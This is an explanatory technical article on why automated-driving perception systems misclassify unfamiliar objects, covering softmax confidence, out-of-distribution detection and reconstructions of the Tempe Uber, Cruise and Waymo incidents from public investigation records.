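# Why vehicle perception systems misclassify unfamiliar objects, and how engineers reconstruct the error afterwards

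## How does a driving system turn sensor data into a category?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a human. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides this work into perception, which builds a description of the surroundings; prediction and planning, which estimate where other road users will go and choose a path; and control, which follows that path using steering, throttle and brakes. Misclassification is a perception error in which the software gives an object the wrong category or an unstable one, or fails to register the object at all. The best-known case is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle.

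Later stages use the category to predict what an object will do next. A car will probably stay in its lane, while a pedestrian may step off the kerb.

### From sensors to a box

Suppose a person on a mobility scooter is crossing the road sixty metres ahead, and the ADS has only three categories: vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian.

Several sensors pick up the scooter. Cameras record its colour and outline. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points at measured distances. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also tracks speed. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo values radar because it works through the heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures cameras. The Uber vehicle in the Tempe crash carried one lidar on the roof, eight radars and ten cameras, according to the *Vehicle Automation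 Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

A neural network, made of layers of simple units, then detects objects in the data. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before. The activations of one layer form a feature vector, or a feature map if they are arranged by position in the scene. The network uses these features to produce boxes, each with a position, a size and a score for every category.

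Resolution partly determines how much of the scooter reaches the features. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, which documents an open-source driving system, gives a cell size of 0.32 metres for the standard lidar detector, so a scooter 1.3 metres long spans about four cells. An optional second detector halves the cell size to find small objects better, but it reaches only 51.2 metres ahead, so the scooter is still out of range at sixty metres.

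### Logits, softmax and the closed list

The raw score that the network gives a category is a logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. Say the scooter gets a logit of 2 for vehicle, 1 for bicycle and 0 for pedestrian. The softmax function turns these into confidences between 0 and 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of category $j$, $K$ is the number of categories and $e$ is about 2.718. The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by 11.11 gives 0.67 for vehicle, 0.24 for bicycle and 0.09 for pedestrian.

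These confidences sum to 1 for any input, whether a mobility scooter or a blank image, because the denominator is the sum of the numerators. No result of the formula means "none of these". The formula also discards the overall level of the logits, since only the differences between them affect the result. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If all three logits were low because the scooter fitted no category well, the confidences would not show it.

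A network of this sort is a closed-set classifier, which means it must divide its confidence among a fixed list of categories. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) makes this condition explicit by writing softmax as the probability of a category *given that* the input belongs to one of the known categories. Under that condition, 0.67 is a reasonable score, but it carries no information about whether the object belongs to any of the known categories.

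Some detectors instead score each category separately between 0 and 1, so all the scores can be low at once. Their list of categories is also fixed.

The system then discards detections whose confidence falls below a threshold. Autoware's standard lidar detector uses a threshold of 0.35 and its camera-only detector uses 0.2, so the scooter, at 0.67, would pass either one as a vehicle. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but loses more real objects. Autoware's designers planned a high threshold for the camera-only detector to limit false alarms, but version 2.0.0 does not apply a high one. In a softmax over three categories, the highest confidence is always at least one third, so a threshold below that would reject nothing.

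### From the label to the brakes

Sensor fusion, the combining of data from different sensors, can happen at different stages. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the software merges the finished detections, as in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026). The lidar detector may then classify the scooter as a vehicle while the camera detector classifies it as a pedestrian, so the software needs a rule for resolving the conflict. Uber's software prioritized certain tracking methods and considered how recent each observation was. Waymo fuses the data earlier. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single encoder that takes in camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects directly. With such a design, an investigator may have no separate camera and lidar labels to compare.

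Next, a tracker links the detections of one object over time into a track, which gives the object's past positions and speed. Autoware's tracker predicts the current position of each tracked object and matches new detections to these predictions. It then updates the matched tracks, deletes stale ones and starts new tracks for unmatched detections. It publishes the result ten times a second.

The label mainly affects path prediction. Uber's software assigned each object a goal based on its category, and it generally gave a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of moving with traffic along that lane. It then combined the goal with the object's track to generate several possible trajectories. If a system of this design labelled the scooter a "vehicle", it would tend to predict that the scooter will follow the lane it is crossing. In Autoware's learned path predictor, an engineer can restrict the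 output to chosen categories, so the label can also determine whether an object gets a predicted path at all.

Finally the planner compares the predicted paths with the vehicle's own. If they cross, it changes the plan or brakes.

A wrong label does not always lead to a collision, because some systems can brake for an obstacle without using its label. In Autoware's *Perception component design*, the planner receives both the labelled objects and the lidar points of anything the vehicle must avoid. These points show where an obstacle is, but not where it is going. This route still requires a decision about what counts as an obstacle, and the design excludes grass, water splashes, smoke, newspapers and plastic bags.

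An end-to-end ADS replaces most of these stages with one network. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that engineers can trace the source of an error more easily in a modular design, which keeps the stages separate. However, *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) points out that errors in modular designs accumulate from stage to stage, and that modules often pass on only a few descriptors such as position and velocity, so a later stage cannot go back to the image to correct a bad label. Waymo says it has moved to fewer and larger models that share learned internal features, but it still keeps explicit objects and attributes, partly so that it can check the system's output while the vehicle drives.

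### Why an "other" category is not a measure of unfamiliarity

Some driving systems include a category for objects that fit none of the others. Uber's software called it "other", and Autoware calls it UNKNOWN. The meaning of such a label depends on how the system produces it.

If "other" is a trained category, it has a logit like the rest, and softmax includes it in the calculation. With a logit of −1 for "other", the scooter's scores become 0.64 for vehicle and 0.03 for "other". The scooter would get a high score for "other" only if it resembled the training examples of that category. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) noted that developers can train on uninteresting objects they have thought of, but not on every possible unknown object.

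An "other" category can generalise well beyond its examples, though how far depends on what those examples are. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add unusual objects to street photographs, then trained a detector with one extra category for them. On a test set of real road obstacles, this detector found 474 of 557, while one trained without the added objects found 142. On a more varied set, which included pictures from the web and crowded groups such as flocks of sheep, the detector with the extra category found 419 of 731.

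A driving system can also leave an object uncategorized. Autoware, for example, groups nearby lidar points into clusters and passes them on as objects without a category. The resulting label means that this method detected something solid but did not identify it, which does not imply that the object looks unlike everything in the training data.

Engineers compute an out-of-distribution (OOD) score from the network's outputs or activations to estimate how far an input departs from the training data. The score is separate from the probabilities for categories such as "vehicle", which must sum to 1.

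### Two ways of being unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the model's training data. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) defines an input $x$ as novel if $p_{train}(x) \approx 0$, meaning that there was practically no chance of drawing it as a training example. Nobody can write down that probability for street scenes, so the formula defines novelty but doesn't provide a way to test for it.

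An input can be unfamiliar because the type of object is new, which researchers call semantic shift, or because a known type appears in an unusual pose, setting or weather, which they call covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the examples of a system that encounters a bicycle but has no category for it, and a system that has all the right categories but has to work at night. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that a good model should flag the new object but recognise the known one despite the changed conditions. The detection methods it tested easily confused the two kinds of shift.

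Some objects do not fit neatly into a category. An overturned lorry, for example, is a known type of object in an unusual pose. It is still a lorry, but the sensors may face its roof or underside. Even if the system labels it correctly, a path predictor based on the assumption that lorries drive along the lane will predict its movement wrongly.

A pedestrian pushing a bicycle is harder to classify as familiar or new, because the answer depends as much on the labelling instructions as on the scene. If labellers drew separate boxes round the person and the bicycle in the training images, both objects are familiar and only their arrangement is less common. If the instructions called for a single box and the only available labels were "pedestrian" and "bicyclist", neither label quite fits, and the combination behaves like a new type of object.

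A person lying under a car also does not fit the distinction neatly, for a different reason. The person is nominally a pedestrian in an unusual pose, but the car may hide most of the body, and the sensor data may then look like an ordinary car with a few stray points beneath it. A measure of unfamiliarity might therefore be low even though the situation is extraordinary.

None of these cases involves an attempt to deceive, unlike an adversarial attack, in which someone searches for a change to the input, often one too slight for a person to notice, that makes the network produce a different output. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, classifies adversarial examples as covariate shift, which is defensible because the object's true category stays the same. When explaining a crash, though, it is better to treat adversarial inputs separately, because they are designed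 to produce an error and the lorry was not. Kuznietsov and colleagues also separate them, listing robustness to distribution shift and robustness to adversarial attacks as different requirements.

### What the error looks like from outside

A failure on an unfamiliar object takes one of four forms in the system's recorded output, and a single object can go through several of them within seconds.

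- Confident wrong label. The scooter is a vehicle at 0.97, frame after frame, and nothing in the output distinguishes this from a correct detection.
- Low confidence. Logits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The top category barely clears a threshold of 0.35, and a slight change in the image could remove the scooter from the list.
- Changing label. The scooter is a vehicle, then a bicycle, then a vehicle again. In Uber's 2018 software each change also made the path predictor disregard the object's earlier positions.
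- Missed object. There is no box at all. Ilyas and colleagues explain that standard training treats everything outside the label list as background, so a detector learns to pass over such objects and the later stages have nothing to act on.

None of these forms proves that the input was out-of-distribution. Classifiers also misclassify objects that are common in their training data, and they sometimes label a strange object correctly. Whether the scooter was unfamiliar depends on what the training set contained on a particular date, and on whether scooters were labeled in it. Scooters may have appeared unlabeled in thousands of training images, in which case the network was trained on many of them as background.

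Ilyas and colleagues trained on NuImages, a public collection of street scenes, so anyone can check which objects it contains and which of them are labeled. Waymo says it trains on the driving record of its own vehicles, once mostly manual and now increasingly autonomous, but its account does not list the objects in that record. Outsiders who call a scooter out-of-distribution for a commercial system like this are usually inferring it from the system's mistake, which is not enough evidence on its own.

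## What did the software record in crashes that involved unusual objects?

The Tempe crash left a public record of how a driving system labeled one woman over more than five seconds. Uber gave the NTSB a summary of the vehicle's data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The investigators used the playback to build a timeline of the changes in her label and predicted path. Waymo and Cruise, another robotaxi company, have released much less about later crashes, but their information shows that a collision with an unusual object does not always begin with a wrong label.

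### Tempe: a label that kept changing

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's test vehicle was heading north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, or 20 metres per second. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left. The street had lighting but no crosswalk at that point. Each entry in the timeline applies until the next.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
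|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left through lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Uber vehicle's path |
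| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the Uber vehicle's lane, fully in its path |

According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar had estimated the pedestrian's speed. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software changed her classification for the first time and treated her as a new object. It therefore had no earlier positions from which to determine her velocity.

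Later label changes caused similar errors, because each one made the path predictor disregard her earlier positions. At 4.2 seconds, her label changed from "other" to "vehicle", and the software predicted that she would stay where she was. At 3.9 seconds, the label was still "vehicle", so the software could use the short history since the last change and a vehicle's assumed goal of driving along its lane. It predicted that she would travel up the left through lane, beside the Uber vehicle. Over the next second or so, the label switched back and forth, and the prediction switched with it. Neither predicted path crossed the Uber vehicle's path, so neither would have made the planner brake.

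Even when her label stayed the same and no history was discarded, the software got her path wrong. Between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, it classified her as "other". It assigned no goal to objects in that category, treated their current location as fixed, and considered them possible obstacles only if they were already directly in the vehicle's path. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds, it classified her as a "bicycle" and predicted that she would ride up the left lane, while she was walking across it. Perhaps the goal of following the lane outweighed her sideways movement, or perhaps one second of positions was too little to reveal it. The NTSB's account does not establish which.

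The record clearly shows a classification error, since none of the labels was "pedestrian", but it shows less clearly where the error arose. Uber's software combined lidar, radar and camera data to classify objects, yet from 5.2 seconds before impact the timeline lists lidar as the source of every label, and it contains no separate camera label. In footage from the system's forward camera, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving, so there is no second result to compare.

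### Did the missing crosswalk cause the wrong label?

The NTSB's description of the software does not support its explanation of the error. It writes that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

A few pages earlier, the same document describes a different limitation. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk, so the path predictor did not assume they were trying to cross. It could still predict a path from their observed speed, provided the software kept detecting them as pedestrians. This rule applies after classification, which suggests that the software could label people as pedestrians away from crosswalks.

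The NTSB's sentence about the crosswalk could still be literally true if Uber's classifier used the map as an input and scored "pedestrian" lower where there was no crosswalk. Neither NTSB document mentions such an input. The final report repeats the sentence almost unchanged, but then explains that the software predicted the wrong path because it never labelled her a pedestrian and dropped her history when the label changed, both of which appear in the timeline.

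The sentence probably combines two separate limitations. The missing crosswalk explains why the system would have assigned no goal even to a correctly labelled pedestrian. There is still no public explanation for the wrong label. An engineer who took the sentence at face value when trying to repair the system would look for a fault in how the classifier used the map, but the fault might lie in how it handled a person and a bicycle together, seen from the side at night.

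### From the label to the collision

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label changed to "other" again (the first NTSB document calls this category "unknown"). The woman was now partly in the Uber vehicle's lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right, assuming she would stay put. At 1.2 seconds, it labelled her a bicycle again and predicted that her path would be in the vehicle's lane. Steering around her was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

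The system then held back its planned braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, or gave the human operator time to take over. According to the final report, the operator received no alert when the delay began. She had been looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up about one second before impact.

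According to the NTSB, Uber's design defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Under the second limit, the brakes would take 1.4 seconds to build up to the maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. When the delay ended, the system still could not avoid the collision within its limits, and the design did not allow it to brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph, killing her.

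The system planned a right turn at the next junction 3.6 seconds before impact, and the vehicle began to slow for it before the software registered an emergency. Someone who looked only at the recorded speeds could mistake this slowing for a response to the emergency.

Tempe involved a classification error, a prediction error and a planner that could not respond at a late stage. The early errors probably mattered most. The vehicle was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Stopping from 20 metres per second in that distance takes a steady deceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared, well within Uber's limits even with some allowance for braking force to build up. If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian from then on, it could have used her speed to predict that she would cross the vehicle's path, and ordinary braking might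 have been enough.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the software. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber did not adequately manage the known limits of its system, including the inability to classify this pedestrian and predict her path.

### San Francisco: a correct label, then a lost position

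On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the lane of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and included a redacted version of Exponent's analysis in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

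Unlike Uber's software, Cruise's labelled the woman correctly at first. It detected her about 38 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her across the car's lane and into the Nissan's. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan then became consistent with a collision between them. However, the planner only checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's, not what might happen if the woman and the Nissan collided. Perception was working, so this was a limitation of prediction and planning.

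The Nissan struck the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within a second of that impact, the Cruise software began to classify and track her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. By then the Nissan had carried her on its bonnet and roof and thrown her face down onto the road. The software may have failed to label her correctly because a tumbling or prone person is a known type of object in a very unusual pose, but Exponent does not give this explanation in its published text.

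About 0.25 seconds before impact, the car sent steering and braking commands because it had detected "occupied space" ahead, though it had no accurate track of the object there. It braked for the obstacle without relying on its label, but too late to slow the car much. The speed fell from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

Experts disagree about how much earlier the car could have braked. Exponent calculated that a braking request 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, and concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues from the same figure that stopping in time was physically possible. The woman landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before impact, so a system that began to react only then would have had no time to process the detection. To stop in time, it would have had to treat the earlier collision, in full view a few feet away, as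 a warning. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks it should have, and notes that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

#### What happened after the impact

The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, Cruise's software used the tracked objects nearby to determine which side of the car had been hit. The car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar, leaving only a raised leg in view, and her tracked position was wrong. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. After pausing for less than a tenth of a second, the car moved off with the woman underneath.

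From the impact until the car's final stop, a wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them or her. The car eventually stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

Exponent found that the intermittent classification of the pedestrian did not contribute to the dragging. After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user, including objects with no label, so a correct "pedestrian" label would have led to the same response. The perception error that mattered was the wrong position, and the mistaken map and the pull-over rule compounded it.

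In its summary, Cruise wrote that the car "incorrectly classified the collision" as a side impact. That error was about the type of impact, not whether the software classified the woman as a pedestrian.

Koopman places less weight on the details of the impact than on what the system had already recorded. It had tracked a pedestrian until a nearby car hit her, then behaved as if she were no longer there. He argues that the automated vehicle should not have moved again without a remote operator's approval. Exponent had found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults, which for Koopman points to a functional insufficiency, meaning that each part worked as designed but the design could not handle the situation.

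Outsiders cannot check much of this against the data. In the public version of Exponent's report, most of the description of the perception system is redacted. Two analysis sections, one on the approach to the impact and one on what followed it, are almost entirely redacted, including their titles. Cruise said it had removed confidential business information. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and said it did not have time to evaluate every relevant aspect of the software.

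### Three Waymo recalls

Waymo's public evidence comes from recall reports, which manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, when they recall a product in the United States. Waymo owns the vehicles in these recalls, so a recall mostly means updating the software. The reports describe the defect in a paragraph or two and don't include a timeline of the labels the software assigned.

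#### The utility pole

In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that together made such a collision possible. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had given it a low "damage score". It was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

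Waymo does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, so that the car can drive over a paper bag but not into a bollard. The software must have detected the pole in order to score it. The report does not show whether the software also mislabeled the pole. It might have classified the pole correctly and still scored it too low, or scored it too low because it mistook the pole for something softer. The record does establish a perception error in an attribute other than the category, combined with a gap in the map. Waymo corrected both, although by its own account either correction would have removed one of the four conditions necessary for the crash.

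#### The towed pickup

The second recall involves an ordinary pickup that was moving in an unusual way. In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards. The pickup's rearmost axle was steered to one side, so the pickup hung out at an angle, partly in the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane clipped it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt in either collision.

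According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may incorrectly predict the future motion of a vehicle towed in this way. This is a prediction error, and nothing in the report suggests that the software gave the pickup any label other than "vehicle", which would have been correct. The case resembles that of the overturned lorry, where a correct category leads to a wrong assumption about movement. Waymo does not say what motion its software predicted, so it is unclear whether the error came from the direction the pickup was facing, its connection to the truck or something else.

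Minutes after the first collision, a different Waymo car with its own sensors hit the same pickup, so a momentary sensor fault is an unlikely explanation. Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare, but they evidently caused the same failure more than once. The company updated the software in all 444 affected vehicles.

#### The freeway construction zones

The largest of the three recalls covers 3,871 vehicles and involves whole scenes rather than single objects. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction.

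Waymo writes that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs. This suggests a perception error, but the software may have either missed the signs or detected them without registering that the ramp was closed. In the Bay Area, according to Waymo, the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Failing to recognise the zone would be a perception error, while recognising it and driving in to avoid something else would be a planning error. Waymo does not say in the report which reason applied to which car.

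A passenger's account also does not show what the software recognised. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade described a ride in May in which his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance. The software could have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it could have recognised the zone but ranked another danger higher.

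The remedy addresses both possible errors. In the first version of its report, dated 17 June, Waymo promised only to improve how its cars avoid construction zones and detect when they are inside one. According to the amended version of 2 July, the new software recognises the zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. The last change helps whichever error occurred, because the car no longer has to be certain about the scene before it slows down. But the remedy is weak evidence about the cause, because a company can fix two problems without knowing how much each contributed.

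Other incidents look more like planning errors than perception errors. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, so the software had at least responded to the bus, but the car then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

### What the published records leave out

None of the public documents on these five cases contains logits, confidences or activations from the networks involved. For Tempe, the NTSB published the labels and predicted paths that the software output. Exponent had wider access at Cruise. It reviewed the perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame in the company's visualisation tool and interviewed its engineers. The unredacted text of Exponent's report mentions no analysis of a network's activations, although the redacted pages could conceivably contain one.

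NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of a defect. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in both of its 2024 reports and left the field empty in both versions of the 2026 report. After the Bay Area incidents, the company restricted freeway driving until it could identify the root causes. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June, a week before the amended report, but that report includes no findings about the cause.

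The Tempe timeline is detailed, but without scores it doesn't show how confident the classifier was when the label switched from "vehicle" to "other" and back. The two scores may have been nearly equal, so that a small change in the lidar points was enough to reverse their order, or the classifier may have been highly confident each time and wrong each time.

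## Why can a classifier be confident about an object it was never trained on?

Tests on networks other than Uber's show that a classifier can be highly confident about an object that fits none of its categories, though Uber's may not have been confident in its wrong labels. Ordinary training can produce such confidence without a software bug.

### What training rewards

During training, software adjusts the network to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's confidences are from the correct labels. The usual loss for one example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the confidence in the correct category. If the network classifies a bicycle as "bicycle" with confidence 0.67, the loss is about 0.4, and if the confidence is 0.993, the loss is about 0.007.

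The total loss counts only the training examples. If none of them is a mobility scooter, the network's confidence in labeling one doesn't affect the loss. Training therefore teaches the network to separate the known categories, but not to have low confidence on other objects. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) write in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that even after a network labels almost every training example correctly, it can keep reducing its loss by becoming more confident.

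The scooter from the earlier example had logits of 2 for vehicle, 1 for bicycle and 0 for pedestrian, which gave a confidence of 0.67 in "vehicle". Multiplying all three by five gives 10, 5 and 0. Their exponentials are about 22,026, 148 and 1, so the confidence in "vehicle" rises to 22,026 divided by 22,176, or 0.993. Scaling up the weights and constants of the network's last layer can produce this change, and it lowers the loss on every training example the network already labels correctly. It also raises the confidence that the scooter is a vehicle, although the image contains no more evidence of one than before.

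### A proof about inputs far from the data

In ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, confidence generally approaches 1 as the input moves farther from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this result. The units in these networks replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged.

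Multiplying almost any input $x$, which for an image is a list of pixel values, by a growing number $\alpha$ gives points along a ray, a straight line that starts at zero and never ends. The proof concerns how the logits change along this ray.

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within a region the same units output zero, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
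2. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and enter it again. The ray has only finitely many regions to cross, so it eventually stays in one of them.
3. From there on, the logit of category $k$ is $s_k\alpha + a_k$, with a fixed slope $s_k$ and a fixed constant $a_k$.
4. The logit with the steepest slope rises above the others by an ever larger margin. Softmax depends only on these margins, so the confidence in that category approaches 1.

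Suppose the slopes in the last region are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the constants are zero. At $\alpha = 10$, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the top confidence is 0.67. At $\alpha = 50$, five times as far along the ray, the logits are five times as large, at 10, 5 and 0, and the top confidence rises to 0.993.

The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units. It assumes that no two categories have identical weights on the input within a region, which Hein and colleagues expect of any normally trained network. "Almost any" excludes directions in which two categories tie for the steepest slope, and a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of being one of these. Dividing all the logits by a constant would only slow the rise in confidence. A radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to training examples, instead gives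 all categories nearly equal confidence when the input is far from every example.

#### Real pixels have limits

In a real image, $\alpha$ cannot grow forever because a pixel has a minimum and a maximum value, usually scaled to 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images, but they still tested the construction by multiplying images of random noise until four ordinarily trained networks reached 99.9% confidence. The typical factor ranged from 1.5 to 28.1 depending on the network, and most of the results were no longer valid images. When the researchers forced the pixel values back into the valid range, each network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. High confidence on meaningless input is therefore possible with valid pixel values, but a vehicle's camera will not encounter rescaled noise.

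The theorem also does not establish which category will score highest, or how confident the network will be at any particular distance. It concerns inputs multiplied by a large number, whereas a photograph of a mobility scooter has pixel values much like those of any other street scene. The proof does not cover transformers, because their attention layers multiply activations by one another and so are not linear within regions.

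Another experiment by Hein and colleagues suggests that confident errors on photographs have a different cause. They retrained a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories of animals and vehicles, teaching it to give equal confidence to all ten when shown noise. They also adjusted the noise during training to make the network as confident as possible, so that it would learn from the worst cases. The table gives the average top confidence with and without this training.

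| Images | Ordinary training | Extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| The ten familiar categories | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Objects from 100 other categories | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |

The extra training worked perfectly on noise, lowering the top confidence to 0.1, the minimum possible with ten categories. It also worked well on house numbers, but it made almost no difference to photographs of unfamiliar objects or classrooms, perhaps because these share more of their structure with the familiar photographs. An engineer who made a vehicle's classifier less confident about noise might not have changed how it handles a scooter.

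### Familiar parts, missing features and backgrounds

A network trained without any images of mobility scooters has probably still been trained on many images of wheels and handlebars. Suppose its last layer adds 3 to the bicycle logit for wheels and 3 for handlebars. It also adds 3 to the vehicle logit for wheels and subtracts 2 for handlebars, while neither feature changes the pedestrian logit. The scooter's logits are then 6 for bicycle, 1 for vehicle and 0 for pedestrian, which gives "bicycle" a confidence of 0.99.

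The scooter also has a padded seat with armrests, from which a person could tell that it is not a bicycle, but in this example the seat does not affect the result. If no training category had such a seat, training did not require the network to learn a feature for it or to lower the bicycle logit when one appears.

A real detector made a similar error with a giraffe, which it labelled a horse with a confidence of 0.96. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) uses the case to illustrate how a detector's later layers can lose information. At a layer before those that only find and label the known categories, the giraffe's features were further from those categories than the features of all but about 0.2% of comparable detections of known objects. The features at that layer showed that the giraffe was unusual, but the detector's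 final confidence did not reflect this. The giraffe's four legs and long head may have led to the label "horse", although the example does not establish which features did.

In two different detector designs, Lee and colleagues found that this kind of distance separated unknown objects best just before the category-specific layers, and much less well after them. They attribute this to the fact that a network can discard information that doesn't help with its task. But they note that a small classifier trained on a later layer can still recover some of this information, which may survive in a few of the many directions that the distance adds together.

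The label can also depend on what surrounds the object. *AUTHENTICATION* (Zarei, Jutras et al., 2025) kept the image of a car, lorry or drone unchanged and used an image generator to replace everything around it with fog, snow, glare and other conditions. Of the generated images, 6.58% caused a detector to miss the object, mislabel it or report objects that were not there. In one, the detector labelled the car a truck and also reported an aeroplane. Only the surroundings had changed, so they must have caused the errors. The percentage is a poor guide to error rates on real roads, though, because the study steered the generator towards images that would make the detector fail. Cars are also familiar objects. When an object is unfamiliar, the road around it might provide evidence for "vehicle" that is missing from the object itself.

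Surface texture could have a similar effect. If a network has learned to associate glossy painted metal with cars, a large metal sculpture on a trailer may raise the vehicle logit regardless of its shape.

### The pose experiment

Classifiers can also make confident errors about familiar objects seen from an unfamiliar angle. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 30 detailed computer models of objects a driver might encounter, including a school bus, a fire engine and a traffic light. The main classifier was Inception-v3, a then widely used network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

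The researchers first checked that the network could recognise the models. It labelled 83% of ordinary views correctly, slightly better than its score on real photographs. They then showed each object at random rotations, positions and distances from the virtual camera, under three levels of light. They kept the background plain so that the network could not use it to guess the label. The network labelled the median object correctly in only 3.09% of the images.

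That figure does not measure the error rate in driving, because the random poses included objects so far away that they appeared small and buses standing on end, whereas most buses on an ordinary road are upright. Correct labels were concentrated among the objects closer to the camera, so distance accounts for some of the failures. Still, tilting an object by about 8 degrees from a pose the network had labelled correctly could produce an error.

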